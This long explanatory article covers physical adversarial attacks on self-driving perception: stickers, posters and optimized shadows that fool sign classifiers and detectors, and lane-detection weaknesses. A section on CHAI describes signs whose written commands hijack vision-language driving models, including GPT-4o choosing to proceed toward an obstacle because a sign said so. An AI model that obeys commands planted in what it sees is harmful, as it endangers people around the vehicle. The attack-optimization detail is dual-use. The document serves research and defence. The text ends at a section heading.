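# Adversarial stickers and shadows: how stop-sign and lane detection fail in self-driving cars, and what training does about it

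## How a car's cameras read signs and lane lines

Many new cars have a camera behind the windshield and software that searches its images for traffic signs and lane lines. *Traffic sign recognition* finds and identifies the signs, and *lane detection* locates the painted lines. Both now rely largely on deep neural networks, programs with very many adjustable numbers that developers tune on large sets of labelled images. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offered camera-based sign recognition.

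These networks do well on ordinary roads, but they misread some images that give a human driver no trouble. They may mistake a stop sign with a few stickers on it for a different sign, or miss it entirely. They may also mistake a shadow on the road or a reflection on wet asphalt for a lane line.

How much such an error matters depends partly on who is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Levels 4 and 5, which cover driverless operation, the system does all the driving and no human has to be ready to take over. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. Automatic emergency braking has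 no level because it steps in only briefly.

### From image to sign

A sign recognition system has to detect a sign, classify it, track it over several frames and then act on it. In modern systems, one network, the detector, handles both detection and classification. It takes in a whole camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "stop sign") and a confidence score. The software then discards boxes with scores that are too low. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. They are slower but have a reputation for accuracy.

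Tracking is necessary because a sign looks tiny for most of the approach. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated camera on its test vehicle, with images 1,280 pixels wide that cover 90 degrees. By simple geometry, a sign 75 centimetres across is about 10 pixels wide in those images at 50 metres and about 48 pixels wide at 10 metres. A car at 30 mph covers 50 metres in a little under four seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames per second takes about 75 pictures in that time. The detector will probably miss the sign in some of them. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next and bridges short gaps, typically of less than three seconds according to Wang and colleagues. They also found that some commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position, a design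 they call spatial memorization.

Cars use the result in different ways. A car may show the sign on the dashboard or warn the driver, and some systems adjust the driving themselves. When the car should respond also depends on the sign. It needs to respond to a stop sign before reaching it, but a new speed limit applies only from the sign onward. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign.

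Some experiments use a *classifier*, which is a simpler program than a detector. A classifier receives a small picture already cropped around the sign and returns a probability for every class on its list. It can't report that there is no sign unless its developers put that option on the list. A detector has to find the sign among trees, poles and parked cars, and it weighs many overlapping candidate boxes before settling on one. A successful attack on one is therefore weak evidence about the other. Stickers that turn "stop" into "speed limit" for a classifier might have no effect on a detector, or might make it miss the sign entirely.

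### From image to steering

*Automated lane centering* is driver assistance that steers a car along the middle of the detected lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. The software first crops the camera frame to the road ahead. A network then marks points on the lane lines, and the software fits a smooth curve to each line's points. Next, the system computes a desired path, normally halfway between the left and right curves. Finally, a controller calculates the steering angle that follows this path as closely as the car's physical limits allow, and the steering motor applies it.

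Mistakes pass down this chain predictably. If the network places the right-hand line one metre too far to the left, the midpoint moves half a metre to the left, and the controller steers toward it. The later steps cannot distinguish a real line from a false one because they receive only the curves.

A single bad frame has very little effect, so an error has to last over many frames to become dangerous. Sato and colleagues worked with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose control loop runs 100 times a second and can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees each time. Even if the network gets one frame completely wrong, the steering angle changes by no more than 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

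Lasting errors also compound. When a car drifts to the right, its camera takes the next picture from further right, so the network gets a view of the road that it would never have received if the car had stayed in the middle. Testing a network on recorded video leaves this effect out. A *closed-loop test* includes it because the model's output steers a real or simulated car, which changes what the camera records next.

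Lane detection networks differ mainly in the form of their output, and Zhang and colleagues sort them into five families. Segmentation networks, such as SCNN, label each pixel as lane line or background. Keypoint networks, such as GANet, find points on the markings and group them into lines. Anchor-based networks, such as LaneATT and CLRNet, start from a fixed set of reference lines and adjust them to fit the image. Row-wise networks, such as UFLD, pick the most probable position of a line in each row of the image. Parameter-based networks, such as BezierLaneNet, directly output the coefficients of a curve. Some driving models have no separate lane detection step and compute a steering angle directly from the image.

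### Shade and paint

A simple model of light explains why shadows cause trouble for any of these designs. The brightness of a matte surface in a camera image is roughly the product of two things:

brightness = illumination × reflectance

Illumination is the light that falls on a surface, and reflectance is the share of that light the surface sends back. The camera records only the product of the two. As a made-up example, suppose asphalt reflects 0.1 of the light, white paint reflects 0.5, and a shaded spot receives 0.2 of full sunlight.

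| Surface | Illumination | Reflectance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit paint | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Sunlit asphalt | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Shaded paint | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Shaded asphalt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Shaded paint and sunlit asphalt have the same brightness, so no single brightness threshold can separate paint from asphalt. A program that labels everything brighter than 0.3 as paint will detect the sunlit part of a lane line but miss the shaded part. Lowering the threshold enough to detect the shaded part would also label all the sunlit asphalt as paint.

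A detector can compensate for shade by comparing each spot with its neighbours, because paint is five times as bright as the asphalt next to it in both sun and shade. But sunlit asphalt is also five times as bright as shaded asphalt, so with these numbers the edge of a shadow has the same contrast as the edge of a painted line. A thin strip of sunlight between the shadows of two rails would then have the contrast of a lane marking, and possibly its shape. Zhang and colleagues included this case in their simulated road scenes.

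On a wet road, a film of water acts partly as a mirror and adds light from the sky or a street lamp to the product. If the glare adds 0.4 to both sunlit surfaces (again an illustrative number), paint rises to 0.9 and asphalt to 0.5, which makes the paint less than twice as bright as the road around it.

Besides brightness and contrast, a neural network can use colour, the width and direction of a marking, and the position of the other lane line. The model shows that brightness values alone are ambiguous, but only tests can establish how often a trained network will get the answer wrong.

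### Deliberate attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. In the basic digital version, the attacker starts from an image x and looks for a change δ, no larger than a small limit ε, that makes the model's answer to x + δ wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) formulates this search as a constrained optimization problem. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. An attacker who has the model can search quickly by computing the gradient, which gives the change in the model's error as each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. One simple method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error.

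A *physical adversarial attack* changes the scene rather than the image file, for example with a sticker, a patch on the road or a projected light. The limits on the change differ from those for an edited image file, because a sticker covers only part of the image but may change the pixels there a great deal. The altered object also has to work from many distances and angles, and in different lighting.

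Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box". An attacker who lacks knowledge of the target can try a *transfer attack*, which means computing the attack on a substitute model they do have and then using it on the target.

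Researchers disagree about whether to assume that an attacker knows how a car's software works. Sato and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, arguing that anyone can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, and that some systems are open source. Wang and colleagues consider transfer attacks more realistic for commercial sign recognition, because manufacturers keep their software closed and no general method exists for reverse-engineering it. The white-box assumption seems fair for OpenPilot, whose code is public. For most other cars, transfer attacks are probably more realistic, at least for an attacker without much time and money.

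Two goals are common in attacks on sign detection. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect a sign that isn't there. An attacker can also try to make the system mistake one sign for another. Of these goals, only the last makes sense against a classifier that is given a cropped picture of a sign.

### Natural hazards, and who is responsible for them

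An *environmental illusion* is a natural feature of the scene, such as a shadow or a reflection, that resembles or hides a road marking. No attacker has searched for the worst case, so an average shadow should do less harm than an optimized patch. But shadows are common, and a guard rail's shadow falls across the same lane in front of every passing car on every sunny afternoon.

Separate engineering standards cover attacks and hazards that involve neither an attacker nor a fault. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning, but does not prescribe technical solutions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where every component works as designed but the specification or performance is not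 good enough for the situation. A lane detector that loses the line in low sun would be an example. The standard applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and expressly excludes cybersecurity threats and the component faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO lists it as due for revision.

A patch and a shadow can expose the same weakness in the same network, and a manufacturer that assigns them to separate teams could easily fix one problem and leave the other.

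### Measuring failure

A classifier's *accuracy* is the share of images it labels correctly. For lane detection, Zhang and colleagues use a common definition in which a predicted lane point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true point. Accuracy is then the share of true points that the network predicts correctly. A lane line counts as found if more than 85 percent of its points are correct.

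The *F1-score* counts whole lines. Precision is the share of reported lines that are real, recall is the share of real lines that the network found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a set of images contains 10 lane lines and the network reports 12, of which 8 are right, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The F1-score can fall much faster than accuracy. If a shadow reduces the correct points on one line from 90 to 80 percent, accuracy on that line drops by 10 percentage points, but F1 counts the line as missed and the network's version of it as a false report.

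An *attack success rate* means little without its unit, which may be an image, a frame, an approach to a sign or a complete drive. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack always works over one half of the approach to a sign and never over the other. Its success rate per frame is 50 percent, whether it hides a real sign or creates a false one. If the car keeps any detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, an attack that hides a sign fails on every approach, because the car detects the sign in the half where the attack does not work, while an attack that creates a sign succeeds on every approach, because one false detection is enough.

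Sato and colleagues count a drive as a successful attack on lane centering if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they take as the average time a driver needs to react to a road hazard. They calculate that the car must move 0.735 metres sideways to leave its lane on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, where lanes are narrower. A network can be wrong in many frames without the car moving that far. The time limit assumes a Level 2 system with an attentive driver. A slower drift therefore counts as a failed attack because the driver would correct it, but a driverless car would have nobody to do so.

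## Stickers on stop signs in experiments on research models

In 2017, researchers from several American universities put black and white stickers on a stop sign, filmed it with a smartphone while driving toward it, and ran the frames through a program that classifies traffic signs. The program classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in most of the frames. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) describes the method, called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. A dispute soon followed over whether such stickers could affect a real car.

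The networks in these early experiments were research models, many of them free to download, and newer designs have since replaced them. The figures from 2017 to 2022 are therefore not failure rates for cars on the road today.

### The optimization behind the stickers

RP2 is a white-box attack, and it is easiest to follow from a simpler problem with a single digital photograph x of a stop sign. The attacker wants the classifier f to answer with a particular wrong class, written y⋆, such as "speed limit 45". To get there, the attacker searches for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

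λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y⋆)

The loss J measures how far the classifier's answer is from y⋆. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y⋆. If y⋆ is "speed limit 45", the loss is 4.6 when that class gets a probability of 1 percent and 0.2 when it gets 80 percent, so lowering the loss pushes the classifier toward the wrong class. The term ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, where p selects one of several standard ways to measure size. The number λ sets how much size counts, so a larger λ produces a fainter pattern that works less reliably.

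A pattern that solves this problem would probably fail on a real sign, because it would spread over the background, which the attacker does not control, and suit only one photograph. It might also contain colours that no printer can reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues changed the formula to deal with each difficulty.

Multiplying the change δ by a *mask* M, a grid of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the image, keeps the change on the sign. The change disappears wherever the mask is zero, and the areas where it is one become the stickers. The change there can be large, and it has to be for a camera to pick it up from a distance.

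To make one pattern work from many positions, the attacker replaces the single photograph with a collection of views, Xⱽ. Some are real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Others are copies altered by random cropping, brightness changes and geometric distortion. For each view xᵢ, an alignment function Tᵢ transforms the stickers to match the sign, for example by rotating them if the sign appears rotated. The attacker then minimizes the average loss over all the views.

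Averaging the losses penalizes patterns that work from only one spot. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong class a probability of 99 percent from nearby and 1 percent from far away. Its two losses are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31. A second pattern that gives the wrong class a probability of 60 percent from both distances has an average loss of 0.51, so the search will select it over the first.

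This technique is called *expectation over transformation* ("expectation" is the mathematical term for an average). Athalye and Sutskever developed it around the same time, using only simulated changes of view. Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs because they thought simulation could miss some physical effects.

The last addition is a *non-printability score*, NPS, which they took from earlier work on fooling face recognition:

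NPS = Σ (over colours c in the pattern) Π (over printable colours q) |c − q|

For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies together its distances from all the colours that the printer can produce. If the colour matches a printable one, a factor in the product is zero and the colour adds nothing to the score. A colour far from every printable one adds a lot. The complete objective is:

minimize over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y⋆ ) ]

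Here E is the average over views xᵢ drawn from Xⱽ. The classifier stays fixed, and only the colours inside the mask change, in small steps along the gradient.

### What the classifier received, and how often it failed

The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer that combines the results. Eykholt and colleagues trained it on LISA, a public collection of US traffic sign images. LISA covers 47 types of sign but has few examples of some, so they kept the 17 most common. They don't report the number of training images. The trained network labelled 91 percent of the test images correctly.

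A researcher cropped each picture by hand to match the clean sign images used in the optimization, so LISA-CNN did not have to locate the sign.

For the stationary test, the team photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier labeled the altered sign "speed limit 45" and also recognized an unaltered sign from the same position. The black and white stickers succeeded in all 15 pictures, which is the source of the often-quoted 100 percent success rate. Some of these successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37 percent and "stop" 31 percent. Stickers resembling graffiti succeeded in 10 of the 15 pictures.

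For the moving test, the team mounted a smartphone in a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove toward it at up to 20 mph. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. With the stickers on the sign, the classifier gave the wrong answer the team had chosen in 84.8 percent of these frames, while it recognized an unaltered stop sign in every frame. The classifier was not connected to the car's controls.

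Eykholt and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second network, which they had trained on German signs with US stop signs substituted for the German ones. New stickers, computed against this network, made it classify the stop sign as "speed limit 80" in 12 of 15 pictures from a stationary camera and in 87.5 percent of frames from the moving car.

The researchers also tested how much the results depended on careful cropping. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen wrong class less often, in an average of 70 percent of pictures for the US network and 60 percent for the German one. But the networks still gave some wrong answer in 90 and 100 percent of the pictures, respectively. Even the loose crops contained most of the sign, however, and the networks did not choose the crops themselves.

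### The dispute over distance and detectors

In July 2017, Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that conditions on the road would defeat such attacks. They pointed out that earlier experimenters had photographed printed images only once and from close up. As a car approaches a sign, its camera captures the sign at many sizes. If a pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, the car will misread a few frames and read the rest correctly, so a majority vote over the frames will give the right answer.

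They tested this with patterns of their own, using three standard digital attacks to alter photographs of stop signs and fool the YOLO detector. They printed the results on ordinary paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were small, so these distances corresponded to a few metres from a real sign. One of the stronger attacks cut the detection rate from 65 to 29 percent at the shorter distance. At the longer distance, the detector found 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect.

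The researchers also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windshield. The detector rarely misclassified the altered prints. In one drive, it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the others.

The experiment had limits that favoured its conclusion. At 1.5 metres, the detector missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for any pattern to prevent. The attacks also optimized each pattern for one digital photograph, not for a range of distances. Some coarser patterns, computed against a classifier, worked better at the greater distance, lowering the detection rate from 67 to 47 percent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 percent at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at some particular distance, and they asked whether anyone could build one that worked from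 most viewpoints. They had tested angle only in a small experiment.

RP2 seemed to answer that question, so the same group examined it next. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the stop sign in every picture shown in the RP2 paper. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

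Their explanation centred on cropping. If a person crops a distant sign tightly and enlarges the crop to a standard size, the result looks much like a crop of a nearby sign, so most of the variation in distance and angle disappears before the classifier receives the picture. A detector draws its own boxes and places them imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting position within the box. It can also use the sign's surroundings. Resolution may matter too, because the RP2 classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker might have to change more pixels.

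Lu and colleagues were right that RP2 had not shown an attack on a detector, and that cars need detectors. But their test did not establish that detectors were safe. The RP2 team had computed its stickers against small classifiers, so running detectors on them tested a transfer attack between very different kinds of network. Nobody in this exchange had yet published a physical pattern optimized against a detector over many views. Lu and colleagues acknowledged the gap, writing that they did not claim detectors were immune, only that there was no evidence of a successful attack.

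That evidence came two months later, partly from the critics. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described patterns that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including on physical objects. The patterns had to be large, and the researchers called it surprising that such patterns existed.

### Attacks computed against detectors

The RP2 team also adapted its method. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. That makes 1,805 boxes, and the detector will report the stop sign if any one of them scores high enough. The new loss is therefore the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box:

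J = max (over cells s and boxes b) P(stop sign in box b of cell s)

Minimizing this maximum lowers the score of whichever box is closest to a detection. The team also placed the sign at random positions and rotations during the optimization, because early patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved within the image.

The experiments tested a printed poster that covered the whole stop sign, and two stickers on a real sign. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector failed to find the stop sign. The patterns were designed with full access to YOLO v2 (a white-box attack), then tested on Faster R-CNN without changes (a transfer attack).

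| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The stickers worked on the detector the team had computed them for, but they were less effective outdoors and on a different detector. Outdoors, the second detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the sign in fewer than one frame in five. The recordings also began only 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, so they don't show whether a car could have detected it from further away and started braking earlier. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the stickers would work against moving vehicles and complete driving systems.

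In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and made recordings from a moving car. Their objective used expectation over transformation and averaged the loss over all the proposed regions, since the detector could still find the sign if it classified a single region correctly. They printed complete stop signs rather than stickers, and a person could still read the lettering. They computed one design to make the detector report a person, another to make it report a sports ball, and a third to make it give any wrong answer.

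The researchers set up each altered sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove toward the pair at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet away. The detector found the real sign in every frame. Across the three drives, it recognized the altered sign as a stop sign in only 1 of 1,217 frames, and in most frames it found nothing there. Hiding the sign was evidently easier than making the detector report a particular false object, since it reported the intended "person" in 190 of 405 frames and the intended "sports ball" in about 160 of 445.

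This result is evidence against the argument that distance alone protects a detector. But the signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Six others still found the third design in all 15 indoor test photographs. The "person" design transferred better, and two other detectors recognized it in only one or two of the 15. All of these models had learned 80 everyday categories from a general image collection, and Chen and colleagues noted that a safety-critical system would probably not use such a model. They were also unsure whether adversarial training would help against changes this conspicuous.

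Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) provided the most detailed evidence on distance in *Seeing isn't Believing*. They placed stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from 5 to 25 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side, in sun and under cloud. They designed the stickers with a loss that targeted both the detector's final output and its hidden layers, the intermediate stages where the network extracts features such as edges and shapes. They also simulated the sign against backgrounds where stop signs plausibly appear, because detectors learn to associate objects with their surroundings. In head-on tests against YOLO v3, realistic backgrounds raised the attack's average success rate from 31 to 53 percent of frames, and adding the hidden-layer term raised it to 60 percent.

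The hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues worked better from far away. Averaged over the angles, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 89 percent of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in 70 percent at 10 to 15 metres. They explain that the sign is clearer at close range, which makes the detector harder to deceive. For an appearing attack, they computed a poster that the detector should mistake for a stop sign. On a cloudy day, this attack succeeded in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres but, unlike the hiding attack, became less reliable further away, particularly at wide angles.

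Detection at long distances matters more when an attack hides a stop sign than when it creates a false one. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road, so a car that first recognizes a hidden sign at 10 metres may not stop in time. A false sign detected at 10 metres could still make the car brake abruptly.

These frame counts also show that the majority vote proposed by the Illinois group is a weaker defence than it seemed. When the sign was seen head-on, the hiding attack made YOLO v3 miss it in 60 percent of frames, so a car that took a majority vote over the whole approach would miss the sign. A car with spatial memorization would still register it, because YOLO v3 detected it in the other 40 percent.

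Attacks also transferred better to other detectors in this work. Zhao and colleagues report that they succeeded in up to 90 percent of frames indoors and 72 percent outdoors. Hiding patterns computed against Faster R-CNN transferred better than those computed against YOLO v3. An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses could not count on these best-case rates.

A few months before ShapeShifter, *Rogue Signs* (2018) described an appearing attack, in which altered advertisements and logos pass for traffic signs, and reported drive-by tests with printed samples. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues attacked a sign recognition system built on YOLO v5. They added blur and resolution changes to the simulated views to imitate a shaking car camera and a sign that grows as the car approaches. Their attacks aimed to hide a sign, create a false one,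 or make the detector confuse a sign with either any other sign or a chosen one.

Jia and colleagues filmed more than 1,000 outdoor clips, totalling over 100,000 frames, at distances of up to 30 metres and in sun, cloud and darkness. They found the patterns effective against YOLO v5 and reported that the patterns also fooled other detectors. They then claimed that two of the four attacks worked on a 2021 production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed success against an earlier commercial system. Researchers are still developing new designs, as in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

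### Signs whose words act as instructions

Some experimental driving systems replace part of the usual software with a *vision-language model*, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. In one such system, DriveLM, the model answers a series of questions about the scene ahead, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before the system chooses what the car should do. A model that can read may also follow written instructions from someone other than its operator.

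*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness with signs that carry readable commands. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI"; embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The attack is black-box, but the researchers assume that the attacker knows the task and the operator's standing instructions to the model.

The program searches over both a sign's wording and its appearance. In each round, it tries a range of candidates, keeps those that most often produce the attacker's chosen decision, and looks for better ones similar to them. It scores each candidate over several images so that the finished sign does not depend on one exact view. RP2 averages over views for the same reason, but it varies the colours of individual pixels rather than words and a few visual properties.

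With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the vision-language model, the signs made DriveLM choose the attacker's action in 81.8 percent of the images used for the search and 81.9 percent of new images. Without a sign, it chose that action in 2.1 percent of the new images. The signs had a much weaker effect on InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose weights are public. Its rate on new images rose from 33.1 to 51.3 percent, with wide variation around both figures. Both models date from 2024, and later models may respond differently.

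These DriveLM tests used still images. The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car. A second robot blocked the way ahead, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4.3 percent of the photographs without a sign, 87.8 percent with a sign on the obstacle, and 92.5 percent with a sign beside the route. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but recommended it anyway because the sign suggested it was safe.

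The main difference between a CHAI sign and an RP2 sticker is that the CHAI sign works largely through its meaning. GPT-4o read the sign correctly, recognized the obstacle and still made the wrong decision. An RP2 sticker has no meaning that a driver could read. Its colours happen to shift a particular network's internal calculations toward the wrong class, which is why it often fails on another network. Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL on new images because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's ability to read could make it more vulnerable to CHAI signs, whereas a clearer view of an ordinary stop sign helps a conventional detector resist stickers meant to hide the sign.

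The two kinds of attack overlap. In one example, the same word on a sign failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another. To separate the two effects, Burbano and colleagues tested DriveLM with GPT-4o on signs meant to make the car proceed. Words chosen by a search succeeded in 66.2 percent of images, even in a plain design. An optimized design with words that had not gone through the search succeeded in 58.3 percent, and combining the chosen words with the optimized design raised the rate to 84.2 percent. In their other tasks, which involved drones, the choice of words made a larger difference.

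CHAI signs also differ in how noticeable they are to people. Anyone who can read one may notice that it does not belong there, although signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual tests. A conventional sign detector would not follow the written command, because it can only report objects from a fixed list.

Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that look for text in the image or for injected commands in the model's answer, and further training that discourages a model from acting on such text. They did not test these defences. A filter that removed all text would also remove words a driving system needs to read on legitimate signs, such as "road closed" and "detour". To keep those words, the filter would have to determine who put up a sign and whether that person has authority over traffic.

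## Shadows, leaves and snow on traffic signs in laboratory experiments

An attacker has to put a sticker or a printed command on a sign, and passers-by may notice it. Some researchers have therefore tried things that appear on signs anyway, such as shadows, fallen leaves and lumps of snow. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) say in *Shadows can be Dangerous* that they were the first to do this with shadows.

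The shapes look natural, but in each experiment a program searched for the shape or position that would mislead a classifier. The results are therefore adversarial examples rather than environmental illusions, and their success rates do not measure how often a camera would fail on an ordinary sunny day.

### Searching for a harmful shadow

A shadow reduces the light reaching a surface but doesn't change the surface's reflectance. Zhong and colleagues simulated one by converting a photograph to a colour format that stores lightness separately from colour, then multiplying the lightness inside the shadow by a factor k. To find a realistic k, they measured 400 photographs from a public collection of shadow images. Shaded areas had on average 0.43 times the lightness of lit areas, while the two colour values changed much less. The lightness scale follows human perception, so the amount of light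 falls by more than the lightness value does. By the standard formula, a surface that drops from 80 to 34 on the 100-point scale, a factor of 0.43, reflects only about a seventh as much light.

The simulated shadow is a triangle, cut off at the edge of the sign. Six numbers describe it, the coordinates of its three corners, written V. The attacker looks for the triangle that makes this value as small as possible:

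minimize over V:  f_true( S(x, V, k) )

Here x is the photograph, S darkens the triangle by the factor k, and f_true is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The attack is untargeted.

Following the gradient, as the sticker method RP2 does, works poorly for placing a triangular shadow. A pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so a small shift of a corner may change nothing, while a slightly larger one may darken several pixels at once. When Zhong and colleagues estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs, the estimates tended to become extremely large or close to zero.

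They used *particle swarm optimization* instead, a search method inspired by flocks of birds looking for food. The program starts with a set of random triangles, called particles, and gives each a velocity in the six-dimensional space of corner coordinates. It draws every triangle on the photograph and records the classifier's confidence in the correct class. It also keeps the best triangle that each particle has found so far, p, and the best that any particle has found, g. In the standard version of the method, each particle then moves as follows:

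velocity ← w·velocity + c₁r₁(p − position) + c₂r₂(g − position)

position ← position + velocity

The weights w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed, and r₁ and r₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1 in every round. The particles move toward triangles that have already lowered the confidence, but the randomness and their momentum also lead them to other triangles. The search ends as soon as the classifier's top answer is wrong. If that doesn't happen within a set number of rounds, the program starts again with new triangles, up to five times in total.

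This is a black-box attack because it uses only the classifier's outputs. However, it needs the numerical confidence scores, which a car's dashboard does not normally show.

### Results on photographs and real signs

Zhong and colleagues attacked the same two small network designs as the RP2 team. One was LISA-CNN, this time covering the 16 most common US signs in its collection, and the other covered 43 German signs from the GTSRB collection. Both classified at least 99 percent of unaltered test images correctly. The researchers removed photographs where the sign was already dark or in shadow, then ran the search on the rest. The table gives the share of images for which the search found a triangle that caused a wrong answer, and the average number of classifier queries per successful search.

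| Lightness left in shadow (k) | US signs: success | US signs: queries | German signs: success | German signs: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.0% | 27 | 97.4% | 98 |
| 0.43 | 98.2% | 91 | 90.5% | 127 |
| 0.60 | 88.8% | 196 | 80.4% | 232 |
| 0.70 | 72.7% | 293 | 66.7% | 343 |

A faint shadow that left 70 percent of the lightness could still mislead the classifiers on roughly two thirds or more of the images, though finding an effective one took longer. Shadows with nine corners raised the success rate to 99.6 percent for US signs and 97.6 percent for German ones, but Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because complicated outlines look less natural and are harder to produce.

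For real signs, the researchers applied expectation over transformation, varying k among other conditions. They then ran a second search to raise the classifier's confidence in whatever wrong answer the first had produced. They wanted the same wrong answer across frames so that a majority vote would not correct it.

In an outdoor test, a camera moving toward a US speed limit 25 sign recorded 220 frames with a computed shadow cast on the sign. LISA-CNN misclassified the sign in every frame, labeling it "speed limit 35" in 95.9 percent of them. Another test, in a dark stairwell, used a flashlight in place of the sun and covered four US speed limit signs over 100 frames each. The error rate was 95 percent for one sign and 100 percent for the other three.

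These high rates come from a small physical test. The outdoor result rests on one recording of one sign, and none of the physical trials used a stop sign. A researcher drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame of the outdoor recording, the same weakness that Lu and colleagues had criticized in the RP2 experiments. Most of the errors were confusions between speed limit signs, which differ only in their numerals.

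A shadow on a real sign also moves. Zhong and colleagues simulated this for eight German speed limit signs, with a fixed object casting a shadow computed for 8:30 a.m. They checked the classifier's output for every second from 8:25 to 8:35. Depending on the sign, the misclassification lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier classified a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h for two minutes, then as 20 km/h for 46 seconds, and was correct before and after.

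The sun's movement would not protect a car that approached during those minutes, because the approach takes only a few seconds. It does limit how many cars a fixed object can affect each day, and clouds or a change of season would reduce that number further.

### Leaves, snow and projected light

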